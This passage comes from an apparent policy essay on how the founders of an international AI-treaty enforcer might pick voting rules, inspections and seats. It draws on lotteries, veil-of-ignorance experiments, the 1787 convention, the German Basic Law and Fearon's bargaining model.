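In *Taming Chance*, the political theorist Jon Elster (1987) discusses a more elaborate version, in which everybody votes and one ballot drawn at random decides the result. Apart from variations on this method, every voting system has at least one of three flaws: it sometimes rewards people for lying about what they want, it makes one person a dictator, or it can pick an option that everybody likes less than another. Founders who used a random ballot would therefore vote honestly, but they could still vote selfishly.

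A strong founder might still not accept the risk. Suppose the five founders toss a coin to choose between a three-vote and a four-vote rule. In the earlier example, these rules were worth 2 and 5 to a leading state, so the toss is worth 3.5. The state would get 4 with no enforcer, so it would refuse the toss. It would accept a random draw only if the four-vote rule had at least a two-thirds chance of winning.

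Choosing inspection targets by lot is useful, but it does not hide anything important from the founders. Suppose that inspectors visit 20 of 200 declared data centres each month. A country with 120 of them knows from the start that it will receive about 12 visits a month, and will bargain over the inspection rules accordingly. The lottery does remove the inspectors' discretion over which centres to visit. Elster likewise argues that police who cannot prosecute every known offender should choose at random, because otherwise they might settle scores or sell favours.

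In this example, a centre that breaks the rules all year has about a 72% chance of at least one visit. But choosing visits at random makes no use of tips or suspicious purchases, so an enforcer would also need to choose some targets deliberately. A founder with influence over those choices could still protect its friends.

### Drawing lots for the seats

Assigning seats by lot after the drafting comes closest to a real veil. The founders would first agree on the powers of each seat and then draw lots for the seats. Suppose the charter gives a veto to two of the five seats. In the earlier example, a charter that gave vetoes to the leading states was worth 7 to each of them. Suppose also that an ordinary seat would be worth 1 to a leading state if two other founders held vetoes.

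If every founder has the same chance of getting a veto, a leading state's chance is 40%, and the charter is worth 0.4 × 7 + 0.6 × 1, or 3.4, to it. That is less than the 5 it would get from a four-vote rule without vetoes. The state would therefore argue against vetoes, even though it knows which country it is and how strong it is.

Whether a leading state would agree to the lottery depends on what it would get by refusing. If the alternative is no enforcer, which is worth 4 to it, it could accept the procedure and press for a charter without vetoes, since it could still refuse to sign one that kept them. If the two leading states can build an enforcer by themselves, which is worth 6 to each, neither the lottery nor a charter without vetoes is good enough.

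The other founders could offer the leading states better odds. If *p* is a leading state's chance of getting a veto, the lottery is worth 7*p* + (1 − *p*) to that state. This reaches 6, the value needed to bring the state into the lottery, when *p* is five-sixths. But when *p* is above two-thirds, the lottery is worth more than 5, and the state would rather keep the vetoes than abolish them. Odds good enough to bring a strong founder into the lottery would therefore also remove its reason to write a fair charter.

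Unequal odds also restart the bargaining that a lottery is supposed to avoid. If the two leading states each have a five-sixths chance of getting a veto, the other three founders each have a one-in-nine chance. The leading states could then ask for a 90% or 95% chance, using the same threats they would have used to demand the vetoes outright.

Weighted lotteries also produce results that the loser may find unjust. The philosopher John Broome suggested to Elster that when people have unequal claims to something indivisible, their chances should be proportional to their claims. Elster tentatively disagreed, because someone with a strong claim who lost to someone with a weak one would find the result monstrously unjust. A leading state that lost a veto despite odds of five to one in its favour would probably feel this way. It would also gain by leaving, since its seat would be worth 1 and it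 could get 4 or 6 outside.

An agreement can be easier to keep when a lottery assigns the duties. In an example from *Transnational Public Goods*, two countries can each contribute zero, one or two units to a shared good, such as monitoring. If they act separately, in each stable outcome one country contributes one unit and gets a payoff of 1, while the other contributes nothing and gets 3. They could instead agree to let a treaty body choose at random among three plans: both contribute two units, or either one contributes two and the other contributes one. The body tells each country only its own part.

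Each country can expect about 3.67 from this arrangement, more than either gets when they act separately. A country told to contribute two units doesn't know whether the other is contributing one or two, and can't expect to gain by contributing less. The founders would have created this uncertainty themselves in designing the treaty.

However, the two countries in this model are identical. According to *Transnational Public Goods*, unequal countries would also need something like Rawls's veil of ignorance, because otherwise they could argue endlessly about who should get what. A lottery would therefore be most useful when the founders are of similar strength and someone has to take the worse part.

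The United Nations' *Statute of the International Court of Justice* set up a lottery to stagger the terms of the court's first judges. Judges serve for nine years, but five of the first judges would serve for only three years and five for six, so that the whole court would not change at once. The Secretary-General would draw lots to choose them immediately after the first election, so governments voted without knowing how long their favourite candidates would serve. Five of the court's fifteen seats still come up for election every three years (UN News, 2023).

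The lottery was a real veil, but it decided only the length of a judge's first term, and a judge who drew a short one could stand for re-election. It shows that states will let chance set a timetable, which is much easier to accept than letting chance decide who holds a veto.

### Keeping bribers guessing

Choosing adjudicators by lot mostly helps after the founding. Elster describes how ancient Athens chose 6,000 volunteers by lot each year to serve as jurors. At first each juror stayed in one court for the whole year. Later, probably because some juries were corrupt, the Athenians used lots to send panels of jurors to different courts each morning, and eventually they assigned jurors one by one. Somebody who wanted to bribe a jury could no longer find out in advance who would be on it.

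An enforcer could draw nine adjudicators from a large pool on the day of a hearing. If *q* is the share of the pool that is corrupt, the chance of drawing exactly *k* corrupt members is C(9, *k*) × *q*^*k* × (1 − *q*)^(9 − *k*), where C(9, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from nine. Adding up the chances for *k* = 5 through 9 gives the chance of a corrupt majority. The table also covers a panel that needs seven votes to act against a suspect, where three corrupt members are enough to block action.

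| Corrupt share of the pool | Corrupt majority (five or more) | Enough to force a ruling when seven votes are needed | Enough to block a ruling when seven votes are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% | 0.03% | 26% |
| 40% | 27% | 2.5% | 77% |
| 60% | 73% | 23% | 97% |

A briber who knows the panel in advance needs to pay only five people to control a majority. If the panel is drawn on the day of the hearing, the briber has to corrupt half the pool to have an even chance. Even with a 2% risk per hearing, about one of every fifty hearings, or one a year at fifty hearings a year, would have a corrupt majority. Requiring seven votes protects innocent suspects very well but makes immunity easier to buy, as the last column shows.

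A vote of the whole pool would be safer than a random panel when less than half the pool is corrupt, because honest members would always have a majority. If more than half is corrupt, the whole pool would always give the wrong answer, but a panel might still give the right one. Random panels are therefore best where bribers can reach particular people but not a large part of the pool.

Venice combined lots with votes to get some of the advantages of both. Molinari (2020) traces how the city changed the way it elected its ruler, the doge, after one was murdered in 1172. Venice first gave the choice to a small group of electors, then added stages and required large majorities, and introduced lots only in 1268. The Venetians were reforming an old institution rather than founding a new one.

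Venice's final procedure for electing its doge had ten rounds. *Electing the Doge of Venice* (Mowbray and Gollmann, 2007) describes how members of the city's Great Council drew lots to choose thirty members, then drew again to reduce the thirty to nine. The nine elected forty people, and a draw reduced them to twelve. The twelve elected twenty-five, and a draw reduced them to nine. The nine elected forty-five, and a draw reduced them to eleven. The eleven elected the forty-one people who chose the doge. The procedure lasted until the republic fell in 1797.

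Mowbray and Gollmann calculate that a corrupt faction with 40% of a large electorate has about a one-in-three chance of winning, and one with 60% has about a two-in-three chance. Under simple majority rule, the larger faction would always win. They also find that if candidates reward their supporters, a voter does best in a faction with about three-quarters of the electorate, so the procedure encourages candidates to seek broad support.

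But drawing lots did not open the office to outsiders. Of the 75 doges elected this way, 70 came from families that already had a seat on the Great Council in 1297. Florence had a similar problem. Elster explains that in the fourteenth century a committee secretly approved candidates, and the city drew its government from bags of their names every two months. The Florentines later drew nearly half the government from separate bags, which the leading families had filled with names of their choice. A founder of an enforcer could likewise accept random panels and focus on deciding who enters the pool.

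A founder could also try to rig the draw. In Venice, a boy drew the lots, and the official who chose him took the first boy he saw after leaving St Mark's Basilica. Mowbray and Gollmann point out that a faction could have trained a boy and sent him there at the right moment. Elster retells an older story in which Darius and his rivals agreed that the man whose horse neighed first would rule the Persian empire. Darius won because he had arranged for his horse to meet a mare at the same spot beforehand. Elster's remedy, borrowed from cut-and-choose, is that when one side proposes the deciding event, the other should decide what each result means.

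Modern founders have better methods. For example, each of the five could submit a secret number from 0 to 4, and they could then divide the sum by five and take the remainder. If at least one founder chooses its number at random, and nobody can change a number after seeing the others, each result is equally likely. The founders could trust the draw without trusting one another, but they would still have to agree on whom to include.

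### Reluctance, ignorance and lost energy

Governments seldom leave important decisions to chance. In *Random Justice*, Duxbury (1999) argues that people have generally underestimated lotteries as a way of making legal decisions, but acknowledges widespread resistance to them. Vermeule finds it puzzling that the American Constitution contains no open lottery, since at least some of its framers must have known how Greek and Italian cities had used lotteries.

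Elster thinks people dislike lotteries because they want reasons for what they do. They would rather keep looking for a reason, or invent one, than admit that no good reason exists. A general who tosses a coin to choose his plan of attack may confuse the enemy, but people will blame him harshly if the attack fails. A foreign minister who lost a permanent seat in a lottery would face similar blame. Elster also observes that equal chances may seem fair before the result is known, but the loser may then complain of never having had a fair hearing.

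This reluctance is not always reasonable. In *When the lottery is fairer than rational choice*, an interview with Guénard and Landemore (2008), Elster favoured lots where people clearly cannot settle a matter by deliberation. Founders who disagreed only about whether to follow Harsanyi or Rawls might be in this situation, since more facts would not settle how much weight to give the worst-off member. If either rule would leave every founder better off than having no enforcer, they could toss a coin rather than spend a year negotiating.

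Ceremony might make the result easier to accept. Elster notes that lotteries were more common when people could believe that God decided the outcome. Mowbray and Gollmann suspect that the Venetian procedure for electing the doge was complicated partly because the long ritual let the city's leading men show one another that they took the choice seriously and would obey the winner. But doges served for a median of six years, so a Venetian who lost one election would often live to see another, whereas a founder that loses a permanent seat may never get another chance.

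Veils also deprive people of useful knowledge. Vermeule compares a regulator who used to work in an industry and still has friends there with an outsider who has no friends there and doesn't understand the industry. The founders of an enforcer would face the same trade-off. To choose between a three-vote and a four-vote rule, they need to know what inspectors might find, how easily secrets could leak and who might abuse a search. But anyone who knows these things can work out which founder would benefit from each rule.

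Choosing officials by lot can bring in people who know too little. In the early fifteenth century, Leonardo Bruni admitted that Florence's lottery had reduced fighting over elections, but complained that it put many unworthy men in office and gave citizens less reason to behave well, because they no longer had to risk their reputations in an open contest. Athens did not choose its generals by lot. An enforcer could similarly draw its adjudicators by lot from a pool of qualified people but appoint the head of its technical staff in the ordinary way. This would protect competence in the job where a mistake could do the most harm, but leave that job open to lobbying.

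Vermeule also objects, more unusually, that veils make people less active. The framers of the American Constitution believed that self-interest motivates people more strongly than impartial reason, so officials who cannot tell what they will gain from a decision will make fewer decisions. Vermeule uses this to explain why the Constitution places more veil rules on Congress than on the president. The framers feared that Congress would do too much and wanted the president to have what Alexander Hamilton called "energy". Vermeule is interpreting the Constitution, not measuring how officials behave, and he does not claim that a new constitution should follow the same pattern.

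The pattern might still suit an enforcer, which would have both kinds of work. Its council could write general rules slowly under heavy veils, while its staff handled emergencies under lighter ones. A random panel that had to learn the subject first might take weeks to decide on an emergency change that Scher and colleagues' draft treaty leaves to the head of the technical staff.

A less active official has both benefits and drawbacks in most governments, but an enforcer's inaction always helps the violator, so a veil that made inspectors less active would favor violators. The founders could reward inspectors for finding violations, but this might lead inspectors to harass innocent laboratories, and a veil could not hide the reward from them.

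Elster's discussion of the philosopher David Hume offers a reason to accept some of these drawbacks. Hume advised people who design a government to assume that every official is a knave, and Elster argues that lotteries fit this advice because they make a system's worst results less bad and its best results less good. Lotteries make more sense in a society with little trust, such as medieval Florence, than in a settled one where officials have some public spirit. The founders of a world enforcer would trust one another little and have much to fear from capture, so they would be closer to the Florentines.

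But Elster also rejects random ballots for national elections, because even a tiny chance of putting a dangerous fringe group in power is too high. The same objection would apply to a lottery that might give one unsuitable founder control over the enforcer's weapons. Lots are safer when the pool contains only acceptable people and no single draw gives anybody much power. Founders also have the least to lose by agreeing to a lottery under these conditions.

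Governments could start to lose interest before the enforcer exists. Negotiating a charter would take senior officials years, and the hope of a favourable seat is one of the things that would keep a government engaged. A procedure that removed this hope would leave only the benefits of having an enforcer at all. Those benefits may be enough for a small state that cannot protect itself, but a leading state that could do well without an enforcer might send only a junior diplomat.

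## Whether people who know their interests write rules to suit them

The sceptics would be wrong if founders who knew their interests wrote fair rules anyway, as would Buchanan and Tullock if founders who did not know their interests still failed to agree. Economists have looked for both results in laboratory experiments that let people choose a voting rule and pay them according to the outcome. Historians have compared real delegates' votes with their property.

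### Voting systems for an assembly of delegates

*Choosing Voting Systems behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Weber, 2014) reports the experiment closest to the founding of an enforcer. In it, 223 people, mostly students in Amsterdam, chose between pairs of voting systems for an assembly in which each member represents a group, as ministers do in the Council of the European Union. A computer cast each group's vote in its members' interest. Participants earned €12.50 if the assembly's decision matched their own preference, and nothing otherwise. When they chose, 115 knew which group they would belong to and 108 did not.

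Each person made 18 choices among three kinds of voting system. Under the first, the "square-root rule", a group's power rises with the square root of its size, where power means how often the group could change the result by switching its vote. Under the second, power is proportional to size, but here power means how often a group would supply the deciding support if groups joined a coalition in random order. The third kind follows no principle. Subjects saw only diagrams of which coalitions could pass a proposal, so nobody could persuade them with a theory.

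One of the six sets of choices had groups of 17, 15, 7, 5 and 5 people, and one of the groups of 5 is "the small group" in the table. The chances are based on the assumption that everyone in a group wants the same thing, and some of the chances follow from Weber's list of winning coalitions.

| System | Who must agree | Group of 17 gets its way | Small group gets its way | Average person gets their way |
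|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square-root | The group of 17 and any three others | 66% | 59% | 62% |
| Proportional | The groups of 17 and 15, plus either the group of 7 or both groups of 5 | 66% | 53% | 62% |
| No principle | The small group and the group of 7, plus either the group of 15 or both remaining groups | 53% | 66% | 58% |

The third system gives the small group a veto. Subjects who knew they would be in that group preferred it to both alternatives, although it is the worst of the three for the average person. Subjects in the largest group mostly rejected it.

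Throughout the experiment, people who knew their group generally chose whatever helped it, regardless of which principle that choice followed. After correcting for the number of tests, Weber found that their choices differed significantly from those of people behind the veil in all six sets when group members had the same preferences, and in four of the six when each person's preferences were independent.

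Behind the veil, people preferred the proportional system to the square-root one only a little more than 60% of the time. Buchanan and Tullock's argument requires unanimity, but the experiment was not quite a fair test of it. In one version, the systems paid almost the same, so people had little reason to agree. The choices were also hard to understand, and 81 of the 223 subjects said they had chosen more or less at random.

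European governments have argued about the same choice. Sweden in 2000 and Poland in 2007 favoured the square-root rule, which gives smaller countries more weight relative to Germany than a proportional rule would. The rule suited both countries, but 47 scholars with no seats to gain also signed a letter supporting it. A founder can argue for a good rule out of self-interest.

### How much people give up for a fair rule

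Engelmann and Grüner (2017), in *Tailored Bayesian Mechanisms*, measured how often people pass up a rule that suits them. They put 45 people into random groups of five and told each person privately how a project would affect them, from a €7 loss to a €7 gain. Each person then proposed how many of the five votes the project should need to pass. The computer picked one proposal, and the group voted under it. A selfish person who expects to gain should propose one vote, and one who expects to lose should propose five. Since gains and losses were equally likely, a simple majority was the best rule for the group.

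People proposed the threshold that suited them best about 75% of the time. They did so in about 64% of cases when 50 cents or less was at stake, and in 83% when the stake was between one and seven euros. Even among people who would gain just ten cents, 65% did so. Higher stakes made people more selfish in this experiment, and a founder's stake in an exemption for its own laboratories would be far larger than any of these.

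These results give Buchanan and Tullock some support. When the same people later voted on the project itself, they voted against their own interest only about 4% of the time. They were therefore more willing to be fair about a rule than about a decision, even though they knew exactly what they stood to gain or lose.

In a second version with 55 people, each person had a one-in-five chance of gaining €14 from the project and otherwise lost €1. The best rule was to go ahead if even one person wanted it. People who would lose a euro proposed this rule 19% of the time, and 56% of the time they proposed unanimity, which would let them block the project alone. Groups that chose their own rule earned €0.47 more per person in each round than groups with a fixed majority rule, but the difference was far from statistically significant. People who would lose a euro voted for the project more often under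 the fixed rule than in groups that chose their own. Engelmann and Grüner suggest that people who had proposed a generous rule may have felt entitled to vote selfishly afterwards, even if the computer had picked somebody else's rule.

Real voters show the same bias. For *Citizens' preferences about voting rules*, Blais, Laslier and colleagues invited people during the 2012 French presidential election to vote online for the real candidates under four systems and then say which they liked best. People preferred systems that helped their own candidate.

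A later experiment in Britain and France gave a less clear result. In *Choosing an Electoral Rule*, Bol, Blais and colleagues (2023) assigned 252 people, in sessions of 21, to positions on a line from 0 to 20. Five candidates stood at fixed points on the line, and each person earned more the closer the winner was to their own position. Each session held four elections under plurality, where people vote for one candidate, and four under approval voting, where they can support as many as they like. Everyone then chose a rule for two more elections, once after learning their new position and once before learning it.

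The veil made almost no difference to the totals, with approval voting winning 60% of the choices when people knew their position and 62% when they did not. Among people who knew their position, those whom approval voting had favoured were more likely to choose it, but the effect just missed the usual standard of statistical significance (*p* = 0.08). The effect may still have been large, since Bol and colleagues estimate that the people approval voting had helped most were about 30 percentage points more likely to choose it than the people it had hurt most. Behind the veil, the most egalitarian people were more likely to choose approval voting than the least egalitarian, by an equally large margin, because it had spread the earnings more evenly.

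Self-interest may have been hard to detect because the two rules produced such similar results. The centrist candidate won 65% of the elections under plurality and 62% under approval voting. Founders might likewise be fair-minded about clauses that affect them all in much the same way, such as the format for reporting chip sales, but less so about vetoes and exemptions, which can favor some founders over others.

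### Sharing power under threat

In all these experiments, nobody could punish a person for choosing a selfish rule. Battaglini and Mechtenberg (2015), in *When Do Conflicting Parties Share Political Power?*, made this possible in an experiment with 324 people. They divided groups of six into "yellows" and "blues", and nine times out of ten there were four yellows and two blues. Each group had to choose between giving every yellow five extra points and giving every blue five extra points.

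Only the yellows could choose the voting rule. Under majority rule they would nearly always win. The alternative was to pick one member at random and let that member decide, which normally gave the blues a one-in-three chance of deciding. With no threat of punishment, the yellows chose to share power this way 12% of the time, and less often as the rounds went on. Some of their choices of majority rule may not have been selfish, since it also produced higher total earnings.

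In two other versions, a blue could give up one point to take seven from every yellow. The yellows then shared power 27% of the time if the blues could punish them after the vote, and 29% if the blues could do so as soon as they saw the rule. This fits what happened in 1945, when the great powers made concessions where they needed the smaller states' consent. But the yellows still kept majority rule more than 70% of the time.

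Majority rule was the better choice for yellows who cared only about points. Battaglini and Mechtenberg calculate that, given how often the blues actually punished, majority rule was worth about 1.6 points to a yellow and the random rule, which shared power, about 0.9. One reason is that sharing power earned the yellows little goodwill. When the final outcome favoured the yellows, the blues punished them 46% of the time under the random rule, compared with 34% under majority rule. People who have been given a chance of winning seem to resent losing more. A state with a seat on an enforcer's council might similarly be angrier about a decision that goes against it than a state that never had a seat.

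The blues' threat was also unusual because a purely selfish blue would never have carried it out, since punishing meant losing a point and gaining nothing. A poor country that refused to join an enforcer out of resentment would be in a similar position. The leading states might take its threat seriously if they thought the country was angry enough and its absence would hurt them.

### What people choose when nobody knows their interests

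A veil removes one source of bias, but people behind it still have to work out which rule is best. In *Minority Protection in Voting Mechanisms*, Grüner, Engelmann and colleagues (2020) showed 130 people in Nuremberg 21 possible projects. For each project, people saw the gains and losses that members of a group of five might receive, and how likely each was, but not what they themselves would get. They then chose how many votes the project should need to pass. Everybody had the same information and the same interest in getting the threshold right.

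Only 34% of the choices were the best available. People asked for more votes when the possible losses were large compared with the gains, but adjusted by less than half as much as they should have. The next table shows how much a group could expect to earn from each kind of project.

| Best threshold | Choices that were right | Earnings under the best rule | Under the rules people chose | Under simple majority |
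|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vote | 39% | €7.16 | €5.54 | €4.62 |
| Two votes | 27% | €4.71 | €3.61 | €3.77 |
| Three votes | 35% | €2.55 | €1.90 | €2.55 |
| Four votes | 24% | €1.37 | €0.25 | €0.23 |
| Five votes | 48% | €0.56 | −€0.93 | −€2.03 |

Overall, people's choices got them 63% of the possible earnings, only slightly more than the 59% they would have got by always using simple majority. Their mistakes mattered most where losses were large. In the last row, the groups would have done better with no power to act.

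Forced searches belong near the bottom of this table. In the earlier example of five founders, the best threshold was four votes. In the experiment, people facing projects of this kind chose four votes only 24% of the time and three or fewer 42% of the time. Founders behind a perfect veil might therefore still create an enforcer of little value.

One common mistake, especially relevant to searches, was to demand more votes when losses became more likely but no larger. Grüner and colleagues explain that this is unnecessary, because members who are going to lose will vote against the project anyway. The threshold needs to reflect how much each of them would lose, not how many losers there are likely to be. However, 59% of the lost earnings came from the 16% of choices that protected the wrong side, for instance by letting a minority with little to lose block a project that others badly wanted.

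About 46% of the subjects followed the best rule fairly closely, while 18% did not respond sensibly to the gains and losses. Buchanan and Vanberg would call this difference a disagreement in theory rather than in interest. Negotiators would have more evidence and expert advice to resolve it than the students, who had a few minutes for each choice.

A test of Buchanan and Tullock's own model was more encouraging. In *An experimental investigation of the calculus of consent*, Hoffer and Niederjohn (2025) had 17 groups of five play nine rounds each. In every round, a group first decided how many votes it would need to choose a point on a grid. Each member then learned their own favourite point, and the group had to agree on a choice. Members lost more money the farther the chosen point was from their favourite, which represented external costs. The group also paid a fee for every vote it collected,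 which represented decision-making costs.

People responded to both costs as the model predicts. On average, members asked for 2.2 votes out of five when votes were expensive and the penalty was low, and 3.7 when votes were cheap and the penalty was high. No group adopted unanimity. Seven of the 153 rounds ended without an agreement, and everyone in those groups earned nothing for the round.

Groups with lower thresholds earned more, though the fee for each vote made this likely. The experiment had no groups whose members knew their favourite points in advance, so it can't show how much the veil contributed. Members' earnings also couldn't fall below zero in any round. A state that could lose its military secrets in a hostile search has no such protection, and would probably want a higher threshold than any of these groups chose.

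A veil may also make people fairer by prompting them to think more about fairness, an effect Buchanan and Tullock did not rely on. In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) ran five studies in which 2,508 participants chose principles to govern AI systems. Participants who did not know their own position more often chose principles that put the worst-off first, and more often endorsed such principles on reflection. The researchers attribute this to more thought about fairness, not to participants' politics or attitude to risk.

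If Weidinger and colleagues are right, a veil works partly by reminding people to be fair, so asking negotiators to imagine themselves in another country's place might help. But the study's participants were free to act on what they thought was fair. Diplomats have instructions, and a government could agree that a veto is unfair and still tell its delegation to get one.

Experimenters can assign interests at random to test whether knowing an interest changes what people choose, which historians can't do. But the subjects in the voting experiments were mostly students playing for a few euros or dollars, with interests they had held for minutes. In most of these experiments the computer adopted one person's choice at random, so subjects didn't need anyone else's consent. They also couldn't leave to set up a rival group or use military force.

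### Philadelphia in 1787

The delegates who wrote the American Constitution had far more at stake, and some of them argued for a veil of uncertainty in almost the same way as Buchanan and Tullock later did. George Mason of Virginia told the convention that the delegates' descendants would soon be spread through every class of society, including the lowest. He argued that selfishness and family feeling should therefore lead a rich man to protect the poor as carefully as the rich. Gouverneur Morris of Pennsylvania asked who could say whether he himself, let alone his children, would be living in the same state a year later.

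Morris's own life supported his point, since he had moved to Pennsylvania from New York and later moved back. But he was arguing against giving every state an equal vote in the Senate, and Pennsylvania was one of the largest states. His appeal to an unknown future supported what his state wanted at the time, as Roosevelt's did when he worried about a quarrel with Mexico. Mason's argument was limited too. It considered the lowest class of citizens but not slaves, and as a Virginia planter he did not expect his heirs to become slaves.

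Elster, who compared the Philadelphia convention with the French assembly of 1789–91, distinguishes between "arguing" and "bargaining". Delegates argue when they appeal to reasons that anyone could accept, and bargain when they use threats and promises. Elster thinks that even insincere arguing can push a delegate some way towards fairness. A delegate who presents his interest as a principle won't be believed if the two match too exactly, and once he has used the principle, he can't easily drop it when it stops suiting him.

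The delegates at Philadelphia did plenty of bargaining. Gunning Bedford of Delaware warned that if the large states broke up the confederation, the small ones would find a foreign ally. The small states won equal votes in the Senate by five states to four, with one delegation divided. Delegates from South Carolina said their state would not join if Congress could ban the import of slaves, and the Constitution prevented any ban before 1808. Elster thinks that meeting behind closed doors encouraged this kind of bargaining, whereas the French assembly debated in front of a crowd and relied more on argument. Governments would probably negotiate the sensitive parts of an enforcer's charter in private.

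Economists have studied the delegates' votes because speeches can't show how often delegates acted on their interests. Robert McGuire's *To Form a More Perfect Union* (2003) compares the votes with delegates' personal wealth and with the economies of the places they represented. According to a review from the Independent Institute, he found that votes were significantly related to the debt delegates held, the slaves they owned and how commercial their home areas were. McGuire's earlier paper with Robert Ohsfeldt, *An Economic Model of Voting Behaviour over Specific Issues* (1986), linked opposition on particular issues to slave ownership, both among the delegates and among the people they represented.

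McGuire also found that personal interests mattered more for specific clauses than for the overall design of the Constitution, as one would expect from Brennan and Buchanan's argument about generality. A delegate could hardly tell whether a Congress with two chambers would make him richer, but he could easily see how a clause about slaves or debts would affect him. An enforcer's charter would have less overall design and a larger share of specific clauses, such as those on who gets a seat, which laboratories are exempt and how large an AI system may be.

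Delegations voted as states, so historians have had to infer how individual delegates voted from notes, letters and speeches, which weakens the evidence. The studies also all relied on the same 16 votes. In *An Economic Interpretation of the Constitutional Convention of 1787 Revisited*, Heckelman and Dougherty (2007) inferred the votes again from the original sources and dropped delegates who had not been present. They still found that personal interests were important. In *Voting for a founding*, Pope and Treier later extended the data to the convention's first two months by combining individual votes with those of whole delegations.

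Better data cannot show what the delegates were thinking. A slave-owner who voted to protect slavery might have been guarding his own property, obeying the voters at home or acting on a sincere and terrible belief that slavery was right. The difference between self-interest and obedience to voters would matter for an enforcer, because a conflict-of-interest rule for delegates can deal only with their personal interests.

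### The German Basic Law

Researchers in the Veil of Ignorance Project looked for signs of founders' uncertainty in the text of constitutions. They broke each text into "power relations", statements that give somebody a power or take one away. They recorded whether the power came from authority, wealth or knowledge, whether it was a power to do something or to make others do something, and whether the text granted or denied it. They expected uncertain founders to worry about abuse by others, and so to write more clauses about authority, more about power over other people and more that deny power.

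West Germany's constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, contains 1,114 power relations by this method. About 79% are based on authority, slightly more than the average for the constitutions in the project, and power over other people is a little more common than power to do things. Both findings suggest a fairly thick veil, but only 2.8% of the relations deny anybody a power, which suggests a thin one.

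The section on basic rights should have been a decisive test of the theory, since its purpose is to protect people from the state. It does deny power more often than the rest of the text. But it relies on authority 69% of the time, compared with 80% elsewhere, and the theory predicts the opposite.

Counting clauses probably does not measure uncertainty at all. Constitutions exist to set up authorities, so any constitution will be mostly about authority. Rights also tend to be written as prohibitions, whoever writes them and whatever they know. A founder certain of its own strength could write the same words as one that feared for its future, so counting the clauses in an enforcer's charter would reveal little about how impartial its founders were.

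The history of the Basic Law is more informative. The Christian Democrats and the Social Democrats each had 27 of the 65 voting members in the council that wrote it. The Christian Democrats favoured a federation with a capitalist economy, and the Social Democrats a more centralised, socialist state. They agreed early on to seek a broad consensus. Their equal strength could have led to this agreement in two ways. Neither party could be sure of governing under the new constitution, which should have made both more careful about how it treated the opposition. They also could not pass a draft alone, so both would have had to compromise even if they had known who would win the first election.

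Other people's vetoes pushed in the same direction. Most of the state parliaments had to ratify the text, and the American, British and French occupation authorities had to approve it. In March 1949 the Allies rejected two compromises between the parties. The Social Democrats then refused to concede any more, and in April the Allies softened their position. The council adopted the Basic Law on 8 May by 53 votes to 12. The founders of a world enforcer would have nobody above them who could reject a draft that favoured the strongest.

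The drafters saw the Basic Law as a temporary arrangement until East and West Germany reunited, when a new assembly would write a proper constitution. This may also have made it easier for them to compromise, because a bad clause would hurt them for only a few years. Brennan and Buchanan, by contrast, expect people to agree more easily on rules that will last.

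## Whether a longer time horizon eases agreement or hardens bargaining

A lasting rule may leave people less sure whom it will favour, as Brennan and Buchanan argue, but whoever it does favour keeps the advantage for longer. Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) argues that states bargain harder over lasting terms and may hold out for years to improve them. The founders of an enforcer would presumably want its prohibitions to last, so it matters which effect is stronger.

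### Why lasting terms are worth holding out for

Many theories of cooperation between states draw on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by cheating in any one round, but both do better if they keep cooperating. Players who care enough about later rounds can cooperate, because each can punish the other for cheating. Political scientists call this concern the "shadow of the future", and many concluded that a longer shadow makes agreements more likely.

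Fearon points out that states have to choose an agreement before they can keep it, so his model has two phases. In the first, two states bargain over two possible deals. Both states would be better off with either deal than with none, but each prefers a different one. Both hold out until one gives in, and neither gets the benefits of cooperation until then. In the second phase, they play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma under the deal they have chosen. If one state cheats, it gains until the other notices, and then cooperation ends for good.

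Patience makes states more likely to keep a deal in the second phase. Suppose that, each year, a deal is worth *z* to a state, cheating is worth *a*, and a breakdown of cooperation is worth −*c*. The state will keep the deal if its discount rate multiplied by the time its rival needs to detect cheating is no more than ln[(*a* + *c*) / (*a* − *z*)]. If *z* is 0.5, *a* is 5 and *c* is 1, a state that discounts the future by 10% a year will keep the deal as long as its rival would catch it within 2.9 years. At a discount rate of 50%, that limit falls to about seven months. Lopsided deals are harder to keep, because the state with the smaller share has more to gain from cheating.

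In the first phase, patience has the opposite effect. If *x* and *y* are what the first state would get each year from the deal it prefers and from the other deal, *r* is the discount rate, and *c*₁ and *c*₂ are what the two states lose each year without an agreement, then

Expected delay = (*x* − *y*) / (*r* × [1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − (*x* − *y*)])

In Fearon's example, the better deal is worth 1 a year, the worse deal is worth nothing, and each state loses 5 a year without an agreement. At a discount rate of 10%, the expected delay is one year, and the states have a 63% chance of agreeing in the first year. At 2%, the expected delay is five years and the chance of agreeing in the first year is only 18%. The delay is longer because a permanent advantage of 1 a year is worth 50 at the lower rate and only 10 at the higher one, while each state still loses 5 for every year it holds out. These figures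 describe the slowest of the model's possible outcomes. In others, one state may give in immediately.

Fearon also considers states that do not know how much a rival loses without an agreement. States that lose less hold out longer, partly to show that they can. At a discount rate of 10%, a state that loses 1.5 a year is prepared to hold out for about four years, and one that loses 1.2 a year for about eleven. Both periods double at a rate of 5%.

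Uncertainty can also prevent agreement when, as in Fearon's account, states do not know how strong their rivals are now. Buchanan and Tullock's founders are instead unsure about their own future positions. Secrecy about unreleased AI systems could cause both kinds of uncertainty, making a government less sure that it will lead but also more inclined to test whether its rival is bluffing.

Real negotiators have more than two deals to choose from. Fearon acknowledges that in models where states know each other's interests and can split the benefits in any proportion, they usually agree at once. When they have private information, either quick agreement or long delay is possible in theory. A state in a larger group also risks exclusion if it holds out. When talks with Britain stalled during negotiations over the Single European Act, France and Germany raised the prospect of a free trade area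 of their own. The risk of exclusion would restrain the minor founders of an enforcer, but hardly the United States or China.

### Arms control and trade talks

Fearon's main historical evidence comes from the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union did little serious bargaining over arms control in the 1950s, when the Soviet Union rejected inspections on its territory. Nikita Khrushchev told an American envoy that inspectors would be unable to resist spying. In Fearon's model, states have little reason to bargain hard over a deal they cannot monitor.

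The first major success, the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, was easy to monitor because each side could detect the other's tests in the atmosphere. The two governments had spent six years arguing about a complete ban, which would have needed inspections. Satellites then made it possible to count missiles, and the two sides reached the SALT I agreements in 1972. By then the main obstacle had shifted from cheating to disagreement over who would back down on missile defences and which missiles to count.

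Talks on AI may be at the earlier stage. The Paris Call was easy to sign because it set no common limits on risk for anyone to fight over. If governments learn to monitor one another's data centres, their negotiations could become more serious and also slower.

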